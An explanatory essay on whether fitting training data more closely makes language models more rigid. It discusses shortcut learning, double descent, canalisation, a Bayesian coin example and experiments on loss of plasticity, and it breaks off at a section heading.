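# Does fitting the training data better make a learned system more rigid? Narrowing, closure and the limits of self-critique

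## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that learns to write text from an enormous number of examples. It learns facts from them, and also patterns, such as which questions people tend to ask and what a good answer tends to look like. These patterns usually help, but sometimes they lead the model to a wrong answer. Suppose a user tells a capable model that he wants to avoid a colleague who takes the 9:40 train, and that the walk to the station takes fifteen minutes. He asks for the earliest time he can leave and be sure of missing that train, and the model replies that he should leave by 9:25, or by 9:15 to be safe. The subtraction is correct, but the advice would put him on the train with his colleague. The model has answered the more common question, since nearly everyone who writes about a train and a walk to the station wants to catch the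 train.

The claim under test is that the better a model fits its training data, the more it depends on the way those data frame the world, and the less able it becomes to notice that framing or leave it. An equally natural reply is that some people in the data do want to miss trains, and a model that fitted the data really well would have learned to read the question correctly. Choosing between the two requires defining some terms, because "fits better" and "less able" can each mean several things.

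### How training shapes a language model

Mechanically, a model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The formula takes in a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. Training needs a score for how bad those probabilities are, and that score is the loss. For a text of T tokens the usual loss is

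loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the average, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit; at one eighth it costs 3 bits. The training procedure computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which small change to each parameter would lower it, makes those changes, and goes on to the next batch.

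The training distribution is the population of examples developers draw their data from, together with any selection and labelling they apply. Fit is how low the model's loss is on data from that distribution, whether or not the model has seen it before, so a model can fit well without having memorised much.

Most companies keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The first and longest stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with the loss given above as the only objective. Two shorter stages followed, one on material rich in mathematics and code and one on long documents. These three stages produced a base model, and for the 32-billion-parameter version they took about 47 of the run's roughly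 56 days.

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same opening words, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. This further training is called post-training, and it uses three main methods.

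Instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss but changes the data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the earlier OLMo 2 models, describes this stage as training on pairs of prompts and good responses. This is still fitting in the strict sense, but to a much smaller and more uniform body of text.

In preference training, people or other models mark which of two whole responses is better. In the classic version, developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert points out that instruction tuning updates the model token by token towards a given text, whereas the comparisons in preference training also carry information about which responses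 to avoid.

The third method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes answers to problems whose results a fixed rule can check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model has no text to imitate, so "fit" loses its strict meaning. Optimisation pressure can still increase, meaning that training pushes the model towards an objective for longer or more strongly. Someone who complains that a model has been "fitted too hard" by reinforcement learning is complaining about this pressure.

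### Fitting capacity

Fit is how closely a trained model matches its data. Fitting capacity is how complex a set of input-output patterns the model and its training procedure could reproduce if the data contained them.

The classical measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. For a class of models that sort points into two groups, it is the largest number of points, placed as favourably as possible, that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, the dimension is three. Three points that do not lie in a row have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and for each of them some line puts the two groups on opposite sides. With any four points, at least one labelling is impossible. If they form a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The measure describes what the models could do with the best possible parameter setting,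 which a real training procedure may not find.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the true labels in a standard image collection with random ones and trained standard neural networks on it as usual. The networks fitted the random labels, and training slowed only a little, even though nothing connected the labels to the images.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, turned this kind of test into a number, the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T:

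EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples drawn from D ≤ ε }

In words: draw n labelled examples from a distribution D, run the entire training procedure on them, and measure the error on those same examples. The EMC is the largest n at which the average error stays within a small tolerance ε, for which Nakkiran and colleagues used 0.1 as a rule of thumb. The definition allows any D. If the labels in D are random, the EMC is the largest number of randomly labelled examples that the procedure can fit to near-zero error, and it measures sheer storage. With true labels it mixes storage with whatever regularities the network has found. Because T includes the stopping point, training the same network for longer raises its EMC. (The purpose of the measure was to explain double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models grow.)

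Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured EMC directly. They trained a network on a few examples until it got every one right, then restarted it from scratch on a larger random sample, and repeated this until it failed. They retried each failure three times from different random starting points. They also checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss, so that they would not mistake an unfinished run for a lack of capacity. On random labels, the networks fitted far fewer images than they had parameters. How much they fitted also depended on architecture and training method. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, fitted more examples per parameter than two rival designs, and networks updated on small random batches fitted more than those updated on all the data at once.

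One of their results complicates the simple version of the claim. Networks fitted many more images with true labels than with random ones, and the size of that gap predicted how well they did on new images. So a network fits its data partly because it has found a real regularity in them, and depending on the data in that sense is just learning.

Researchers measure the capacity of language models in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random token sequences, which contain no pattern to generalise from, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. In both cases storage grew roughly in proportion to parameter count, but the number of bits per parameter depends heavily on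 the set-up.

Even at the higher figure, a model can store only a small fraction of its training data. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that text. The ratio is rough because text compresses well and the measured models were much smaller than this one, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more before the model could memorise its training data wholesale.

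*Excess Capacity Learning* (Dubova and Sloman, 2026) defines three levels of capacity. A learner has constrained capacity if it cannot hold all the details of its experience, sufficient capacity if it just can, and excess capacity if it has room to spare. A large language model in pretraining is constrained, while the image networks that memorized random labels had excess capacity. These terms are relative to the data. A model that is badly constrained on trillions of tokens may have plenty of room for the few thousand examples of a later training stage, so an argument about overfitting that fails for pretraining could still hold there.

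### What "better" runs together

People who say that bigger, better-trained models are more rigid are naming several possible causes at once. These are the model's size (its number of parameters), its fit (its loss on the training distribution), the length of its training, and the type of training, meaning which of the objectives above the developers used and in what order.

Size is the easiest to see, but it is a poor stand-in for the rest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent improvements in general-purpose systems have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A larger model also does not have to learn a more complicated function. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) measures the complexity of the function a model ends up computing. In its experiments with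 both neural networks and boosted decision trees, that complexity eventually fell as the models got bigger.

Model size and length of training also interact. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compared training on examples to which a model already assigned high probability with training on examples to which it assigned low probability. Models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters learned quickly from the likely examples, and training on the unlikely ones never caught up, however long it went on. For two models of 8 billion parameters, the likely examples led early, but the unlikely ones produced larger gains later and could eventually overtake them. Stopping early would have reversed the conclusion about which data were better. These results suggest that the larger models were, if anything, better able to learn from unfamiliar material. However, they differed from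 the small models in more than size, since the clearest case, Qwen3-8B, belongs to a newer generation than the small Qwen models.

The type of training is easiest to isolate when several models share a base. Ettinger and colleagues built three lines from Olmo 3's base model: Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which goes straight to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these lines, along with versions of other open models saved after each stage, to follow what post-training changes step by step. When models from these lines are the same size, a difference between them cannot come from parameter count or pretraining. Two commercial models usually differ in size, pretraining and post-training, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a difference in their behavior.

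### Five kinds of rigidity

A framing is the set of categories, assumptions and habitual solution methods that a model learns from its training distribution. In the opening example, the framing is the assumption that people ask about trains in order to catch them. A model could hardly answer anything without a framing, so having one is not a defect. Rigidity is the failure to change behaviour when the problem, the evidence or further training requires it. It has at least five forms, and each needs its own test.

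| Kind of rigidity | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slower learning | The model has lost plasticity: it improves less on new data than a fresher model does | Give both models the same new data and the same number of training steps, and compare the gains |
| Misapplied habit | A familiar method overrides the problem actually posed | Change one detail so that the usual method gives a wrong answer, and see whether the model still uses it |
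| Narrowing | Variety disappears from internal representations, from answers, or from the set of problems the model can solve | Measure the same kind of variety before and after training |
| Attachment to earlier answers | The model keeps an answer that new evidence has undercut | Present the evidence with and without the model's own earlier answer in view, and compare the conclusions |
| Closure | The system's own means of checking cannot reveal a certain class of its errors | Collect errors that an outside check has found, run the system's own checks on them repeatedly, and look for a class that never turns up |

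A model loses variety when it stops giving wrong answers, and that loss is desirable. Narrowing counts as rigidity only if the lost variety included something that a new problem would have called for. Closure is the hardest of the five to establish, because it means that no amount of the same sort of self-checking would help the model catch an error. A model that misses an error ten times may still catch it on the eleventh try or with a better prompt.

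A system can have one of these without another. If the user in the opening example writes back that he wants to miss the train, and the model corrects itself at once, it has shown a misapplied habit but no tendency to persist in its earlier answer. In another case, a company might tell an assistant to write every date in a house style nobody else uses, and the assistant complies from its first reply. The company then trains the same model further on its internal reports, and the model improves more slowly than an earlier version does on the same reports with the same number of training steps. The model can follow new instructions readily and still learn slowly because an instruction changes only the input, while further training has to change the parameters.

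## The argument that better fitting deepens dependence on the training data

The argument has no single author. Its premises come from separate literatures, on measuring machine intelligence, on the quirks of language models, and on image classifiers that give the right answer for the wrong reason. The writers who supply them do not draw the full conclusion. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Training rewards success on the training distribution and nothing else.
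2. To reach a lower loss, a model has to encode the regularities of that distribution, including the ways in which people selected and labelled the examples.
3. On inputs unlike those in the distribution, the model's behaviour follows those regularities, together with whatever preferences its design and training procedure build in.
4. The model judges its own output with the same parameters that produced it.
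5. So the better a model fits, the more it depends on the framing in its training data, and the less able it is to notice that framing.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion false, because the premises describe any trained model, while the conclusion compares a model that fits well with one that fits badly. The badly fitted model also got its rewards from one distribution and has only its own parameters to check itself with. The argument still needs a reason why dependence should grow as the loss falls.

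### Training rewards success on one distribution

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that any process aimed at a fixed measure of success will take whatever shortcuts satisfy the measure. He uses chess as an example. In the 1970s, many researchers thought a program would need planning and general reasoning to beat the best human players, because those players use both. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without either, and its builders learned how to make a chess program but very little about thought.

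Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a smaller example that is easier to analyze in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes moved to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

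At least three rules would have sorted the training pictures: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test with the same layout can distinguish these rules. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on new examples from the training distribution but fails on different data where the intended rule would succeed. A shortcut therefore differs from overfitting in the usual sense, in which a model already fails on new examples from its own distribution.

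So the premise about rewards is true, almost by definition. It shows that a system can fit the data well with a narrow rule, but not that a good fit makes a narrow rule more likely, because the rule based on shape would have scored the same.

Chollet himself does not claim that fitting makes a system less flexible. He describes a lookup table that handles each new case by finding the most similar stored case. Adding cases keeps raising the table's score on a task but leaves its ability to handle anything really new unchanged. He treats generalisation as independent of prior knowledge and data, so on this view a high score is not evidence that a system is either flexible or rigid. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 resembled his lookup table, but he left open whether later methods would generalise more strongly.

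### What a lower loss requires

Some of what a model learns reflects how people put the data together. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a group of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. They also discuss a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past human decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the names of women's colleges also revealed gender. The flaw was in how people had collected the X-rays and in the labels on the job applications, and in both cases encoding it lowered the loss.

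A classifier, however, only has to find one clue that separates its categories. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual classification loss makes a network likely to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A language model has to predict every next token in text that ranges from recipes to court judgments, and no single clue is enough for that. Text this varied contains many framings, and to fit it the model has to learn when each one applies.

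Suppose that one in fifty texts about catching trains comes from a traveller who wants to miss his train, and that the wording always makes clear which texts these are. A model that ignores the wording and always gives the usual reading a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of 0.14 bits at the word where the two readings differ, and a loss of 5.6 bits there on the rare texts alone. A model that reads the wording correctly has almost no loss. In this example, a lower loss requires the model to recognise when the familiar framing does not apply, which is the opposite of what the argument requires.

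The saving from learning this shrinks as the unusual case becomes rarer. If one text in ten thousand comes from someone avoiding a train, the average saving is about 0.0015 bits, roughly a hundredth of what it was, at a single word in a long text. Other improvements will usually save more bits. If nobody in the data ever wants to miss a train, the saving is zero. The objection therefore holds for framings that appear reasonably often in the data, but not for an assumption shared by everyone who wrote it.

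Adding data helps only if the new data differ in the right way. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcuts tend to remain even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. A hundred times as many X-rays from the same hospitals would leave the metal token just as useful a clue, but X-rays from many other hospitals would make it much less useful. Changing the data can block a particular shortcut. Researchers have done this to make image classifiers rely less on texture, which had led standard networks to label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

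Early language models had the same problem. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored well on a dataset of arguments partly by relying on the word "not", and dropped to chance when researchers removed such cues. Pretraining on a large body of text had not stopped it from learning a shortcut in a narrow task. The later stages of training described above, like that task, use smaller and more uniform data than pretraining does.

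### What happens outside the distribution

Much of the case for the third premise comes from experiments with simple codes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Both models also did much better with a shift of thirteen places than with a shift of two. People use the thirteen-place shift online to hide puzzle hints and spoilers, and it is about sixty times more common in internet text.

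McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer accounts for the coded message. The second is how common that answer is as a piece of text. The claim is only that the model should behave as if it calculated the two separately. With a code, exactly one answer can account for the message, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a model learns the code imperfectly, so several candidates remain plausible and the more common text has an advantage.

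One of the coded messages read "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users". GPT-4 changed "Annathon" to "Annabeth" and "Copyright" to "prophetic". As an example of how this could happen, suppose a model gives the coded name a probability of 0.9 if the real name is Annathon and 0.05 if it is Annabeth, and Annabeth is fifty times as common in text. Weighting each probability by how common the name is gives 0.9 for Annathon and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for Annabeth, so the model outputs Annabeth. If the model learns the code better and the 0.05 falls to 0.001, the products become 0.9 and 0.05, and the model outputs Annathon even though Annabeth is still fifty times as common.

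In this account, the training data bias the model's output most where the model has learned the task badly, and a better fit to the task reduces that bias. This counts against the argument's conclusion, but it depends on what the extra training improves. A model that trains for longer on text with few codes may get better at predicting ordinary sentences without getting better at decoding, and its bias towards ordinary sentences could then grow. "Fits better" describes an average over the whole distribution, which can improve without the fit to a rare task improving.

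McCoy and colleagues limit their results to June 2023 versions of the models, tested with plain instructions. They claim only that unlikely answers are harder for language models, not impossible.

The premise also mentions built-in preferences. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps, tends to steer networks towards simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Which functions count as simple depends on the network's design. The network that sorted stars from moons by location had connections from every pixel to every unit in its first layer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken that shortcut. The people who build a model therefore partly choose the preferences that guide it outside its data, and they can change those preferences through its design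 as well as through more fitting.

### Judging with the same parameters

When a model reviews its own answer without tools or outside help, it uses the same parameters that produced the answer, but its input now includes that answer. The same parameters can perform better or worse on different inputs. For example, McCoy and colleagues note that asking a model to work through a problem step by step can substantially raise its accuracy without further training.

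The argument therefore needs an extra claim, that a model reviewing text will miss the same mistakes it makes when writing. How far this holds is an empirical question, which later sections take up. In principle, it seems most plausible for assumptions that no text in the training data questions, since the model would have had nothing from which to learn the objection.

### Whether more capacity makes a learner rigid

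A related argument is that a model with more parameters than it needs can reproduce every accident of its training data, and will therefore depend on those accidents most. For a long time, statistics textbooks gave roughly this warning. They taught that as a model grows more complex, its error on new data first falls and then rises, so the sensible choice is the complexity where that error is lowest.

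Dubova and Sloman illustrate the problem with this view by fitting curves to twenty points from the cubic y = x − 0.5x³, with random noise added. A straight line misses the bends. A polynomial of degree 20 has just enough capacity to pass through every point, but it swings wildly between them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 also passes through every point, but it stays fairly close to the true curve in between.

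This is the second fall in double descent. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just reproduce its training data, and then falls again. At the threshold, more or less one curve passes through all the points, so the model has to use that curve however widely it swings between them. Far beyond the threshold, infinitely many curves pass through the points, and the error depends on which one the training procedure selects.

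Chicago Booth's *Why AI Models Work When Theory Suggests They Shouldn't* describes how the statisticians Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov explain this preference. The rule "start at −1 and keep adding 4" explains the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11 with two parameters, and a cubic equation can explain them with four. The cubic could also have produced many other sequences, so it gave this one a low probability in advance, and a Bayesian comparison automatically counts that against it. A more complex model can still be favored if its extra flexibility improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. In Polson and Sokolov's framework, whether the second fall appears depends on prior assumptions about the extra parameters. Their work mostly concerns simple mathematical models, so its application to large neural networks is still a suggestion.

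Dubova and Sloman think people may also learn with excess capacity. The Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning, inspired by an AI phenomenon* (2026) explains their idea with the example of a bad burger. Someone who simplifies will remember only that they like burgers. Someone who remembers everything will also know which day of the week they had the bad one, which may be useful because the day can indicate which chef is cooking. The first person has discarded this apparently useless detail, so they can't use it to revise their opinion as the second person can.

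These results weaken the argument that more capacity makes a model more rigid, but they don't show that it makes a model less rigid. The original argument is about how a model handles cases outside the training distribution, while double descent concerns new examples from within it. Dubova and Sloman acknowledge that overfitting can be catastrophic as well as harmless, and they cite some limited evidence that excess capacity makes it harder to extrapolate beyond the range of the data. Large language models also lack excess capacity in pretraining, so the findings apply mainly to later training on small datasets.

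### Canalisation

The closest thing to the full argument comes from psychiatry and is about people. In *Canalization and plasticity in psychopathology*, Carhart-Harris, Chandaria and colleagues (2023) take the word canalisation from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured a developing organism as a ball rolling down a slope cut by valleys. In their version, a valley is a habit of thought or behaviour. Its steepness represents precision, the inverse of variance, which measures how confidently a person holds the belief behind the habit. On this theory, repeating a habit deepens its valley.

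Carhart-Harris and colleagues propose that mental disorders are largely habits of this kind. They begin as defences against distress and may help at first, but become so entrenched that evidence no longer shifts them. *Errors or Adaptations?*, a review of related theories, describes an experiment that shows how a strong expectation can outweigh the senses. Researchers led people to expect the song "White Christmas" and then played them white noise, and some reported hearing the song.

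Carhart-Harris and colleagues regard the deepening of valleys as healthy in most cases and harmful when it goes too far, so their theory does not imply that learning in general makes people rigid. A steep valley may also correspond to a correct belief. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a stage magician, whose clever trick should not persuade anyone that magic is real.

The psychologists and neuroscientists Juliani, Safron and Kanai have rebuilt the theory with ideas from deep learning, under the name Deep CANAL. Their main change is to separate the ball's movement through the landscape from changes in the landscape itself, which the picture of the ball conflates. In a language model, the ball moves during inference, when the model answers a question with its parameters fixed, and the landscape changes when training alters the parameters.

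In the terms used earlier, a misapplied habit is rigidity in inference, and lost plasticity is rigidity in learning. *Astral Codex Ten* describes a hypothetical network that has learned to recognise dogs from a thousand golden retrievers, then sees a thousand chihuahuas and learns nothing about them. A network can also make the opposite error, learning the chihuahuas and forgetting the retrievers. In the original argument, "dependence on the training data" covers all of these problems.

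There are serious doubts about Deep CANAL as a theory of mental illness. Juliani, Safron and Kanai place autism among the conditions with too little canalisation in inference, but *Astral Codex Ten* points out that other researchers commonly describe autism as a kind of overfitting, which would put it on the opposite side. If the model can support either placement, it explains less than it seems to. It also cannot independently support a claim about neural networks, because its ideas came from neural networks. The distinction between the two kinds of rigidity is still worth keeping.

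### Twenty heads in a row

We can use a coin to calculate how a learner's confidence and the range of hypotheses available to it affect its predictions. Four learners each start by putting the chance of heads at 0.50. They watch the coin land heads on all twenty of twenty tosses, and each then gives the chance of heads on the next toss.

Two of them start with what statisticians call a Beta(a, b) prior, a way of spreading belief over every possible bias. After h heads and t tails, such a learner predicts heads with probability

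(a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

With a Beta(5,5) prior, the estimated probability of heads after twenty heads in a row is 25/30, or 0.83. With a Beta(500,500) prior, it is 520/1020, or 0.51. The third learner can represent only a fair coin. The fourth initially assigns 90% probability to the coin being fair and spreads the other 10% evenly over all biases.

| Learner | Chance of heads after 20 heads | Heads in a row needed to reach 0.83 |
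|---|---|---|
| Beta(5,5) | 0.83 | 20 |
| Beta(500,500) | 0.51 | 2,000 |
| Can represent only a fair coin | 0.50 | No number is enough |
| 90% sure of fairness, 10% spread over all biases | 0.95 | 9 |

In the last line, the probability of twenty heads is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, if the coin is fair, and 1/21 if the bias could be anything. The evidence therefore favours the second possibility by about 50,000 to 1, which easily outweighs the learner's initial odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. The learner now almost rules out a fair coin, so its prediction is very close to 21/22.

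The learner with the Beta(500,500) prior is canalised. Its estimate moves in the right direction, but it would need two thousand heads to reach the figure that the Beta(5,5) learner reaches after twenty. The learner that can represent only a fair coin has closure, as defined earlier, so more heads will never change its estimate. Checking its own work will not help either, because a fair coin gives every sequence of twenty tosses the same probability, and by that measure twenty heads are no more unusual than any other result. The possibility of a biased coin would have to come from outside.

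The learner that started out 90% sure the coin was fair moves furthest from its initial belief. It was confident, but it also had an alternative hypothesis that explained the tosses far better. The closed learner would have been more flexible with a richer set of hypotheses, even if it had still started out nearly certain that the coin was fair. This is the simplest reason to doubt that capacity by itself makes a learner rigid.

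The example also shows when the original argument is right. A learner that starts from a uniform prior and then sees 998 tosses of one coin, half of them heads, ends up with the Beta(500,500) prior. More training has made its estimate slower to change, which is sensible if the next twenty tosses come from the same coin but a mistake if someone has swapped the coin.

Suppose the training data come from many coins, nine-tenths of them fair and the rest with biases spread evenly over the whole range. A learner that fits this distribution perfectly treats each new coin just as the fourth learner does, and needs only nine heads to reach a prediction that the Beta(500,500) learner reaches after two thousand. Keeping the alternative open adds at most log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, to its total loss over any number of tosses of a fair coin, compared with the closed learner. On the twenty heads,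 its loss is about 12 bits lower than the closed learner's.

If every coin in the training data is fair, however, even those 0.15 bits are wasted, and the closed learner has the lowest expected loss. The argument therefore holds for data that narrow. A neural network is not an exact Bayesian learner, and training may stop long before it has removed every trace of an alternative, but reducing the loss still pushes the network toward closure.

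## Whether trained networks lose the ability to learn new things

In the coin example, long experience with one coin made a learner's estimate much slower to change. A neural network doesn't keep a count of tosses, so only experiments can show whether long training slows its learning too. Researchers test for this slowdown, called loss of plasticity, by saving copies of a network at different points in its training and giving each copy the same further training.

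Forgetting is a separate problem from losing plasticity, which is the ability to learn new things. A model that learns French and then German may forget some French but still learn Italian as quickly as ever. If it instead keeps its French and German but now learns Italian more slowly, it has lost plasticity. Reducing one problem can worsen the other, since keeping the parameters nearly fixed protects the model's French but slows its learning of Italian.

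*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) summarises an early finding by Ash and Adams from 2020. A network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it did worse on new examples than one given all the data from the start.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a falling score meant the network was learning less from each new task. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which only computes weighted sums of the pixels, and with some settings they did worse.

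Dohare and colleagues also found ways to prevent the loss of plasticity. A penalty on large parameters kept the networks learning well for at least 5,000 tasks. The best method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units (the small computing elements that make up each layer) to random values at every step. They conclude that neural networks don't inherently lose plasticity, and that the loss comes from relying on gradient descent alone. But their networks were small by today's standards, and most of their experiments changed the task abruptly, which does not happen in the ordinary pretraining of a language model.

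### Eight languages and a test in Vietnamese

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, on one language at a time: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and then Russian. Each task was 5 billion tokens of one language. After Russian, the cycle started again with a new sample of English, and training continued for up to 48 cycles.

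After every cycle, they copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which they chose because it has little in common with the other eight languages. Then they discarded the copy, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese. While the copy trained, they repeatedly measured its loss on Vietnamese text it had not seen. The area under this loss curve (AUC) is smaller when the loss falls sooner, so it measures how quickly the model learns. They expressed each result as a percentage change from the first cycle:

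change after cycle k = 100 × (AUCₖ / AUC₁ − 1)

At first, more training helped most of the models. The area fell by 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% for the largest, presumably because practice with other languages makes Vietnamese easier to learn. But the area eventually rose for every model, starting right after the first cycle for the two smallest. The 83-million-parameter model kept improving until the seventh cycle.

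The turning point is where the benefit of earlier training starts to shrink, and the model may still learn faster than it did at the beginning. The 27-million-parameter model reached this point after about 80 billion tokens, but it took 320 billion before it learned Vietnamese more slowly than it had after its first cycle. The effect is also fairly small. Some of the eight languages help with Vietnamese more than others, and these differences often hid the loss of plasticity until Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues corrected for them.

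To test whether the abrupt changes of language caused the loss of plasticity, they trained the three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, as in ordinary pretraining. These models lost plasticity too. The 27-million-parameter model took longer to do so, falling below its own first test result after 475 billion tokens. This result bears most directly on the original argument because the training distribution never changed, yet enough training on it made the models slower to learn something outside it.

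### How the onset grows with size

To see how model size affects the turning point, or onset, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested more often around it, smoothed the results, and fitted a curve to the eight onsets:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before onset. P is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers. For a model with a billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, T is about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. The larger model has seven times as many parameters but reaches onset after only about five times as many tokens.

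| Parameters | Onset (tasks) | Tokens at onset | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 |
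| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Under this law, larger models can train on more tokens before onset, but on fewer tokens per parameter. Doubling a model's size allows about 77% more training text before onset, so a developer who doubled the text along with the model would move closer to onset each time.

The total is better supported than the ratio. The ratio falls only because the estimated exponent is below 1, and with eight models that estimate has a standard error of 0.10. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08, so the data do not rule out an onset that grows in proportion to size. The last column of the table also varies considerably among the models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained.

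The two bottom rows need even more caution because a model with a billion parameters is about three times as large as the largest in the experiment, and one with 7 billion is more than twenty times as large. The larger models also trained with a lower learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes), down to a third of the rate for the smallest. This is normal practice, but the curve may partly reflect the difference in learning rate rather than size.

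If the law held at that scale, the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier would have passed its onset at about 10 trillion tokens, since it was trained on 15 trillion. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would be far short of its onset at about 32 trillion, since its main pretraining stage used at most 5.9 trillion.

### No single cause inside the network

Earlier research suggested several things that might go wrong inside a network as it loses plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured three of them, and none matched the loss of plasticity across all the models.

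Dohare and colleagues had found that many units in their image networks became almost inactive. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count a unit as dormant if its average activity is at most 1% of its layer's average. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, and in the 106-million-parameter model nearly 80% did. In the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but the model kept losing plasticity, and more severely than the two larger models.

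They also looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it uses. A head can collapse, using only a few tokens, or become too diffuse, spreading its attention almost evenly so that it mostly averages over the text. The share of collapsed heads rose during training in the 53-million-parameter model but fell in the 106-million-parameter model. The share of overly diffuse heads rose before the onset in the 106-million-parameter model but after it in the 12-million-parameter model, so this increase cannot be the common cause.

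The remaining possible explanation was parameter growth, since a step of a given size changes a large parameter proportionally less. But the 53-million-parameter model's parameters grew steadily while it was still getting better at learning Vietnamese, and the 106-million-parameter model's parameters shrank for twelve cycles while it was getting worse. Several of these changes may still contribute in combination. Until the cause is known, nobody can work out from first principles whether a much larger model would follow the same curve.

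### Overtraining makes models fragile

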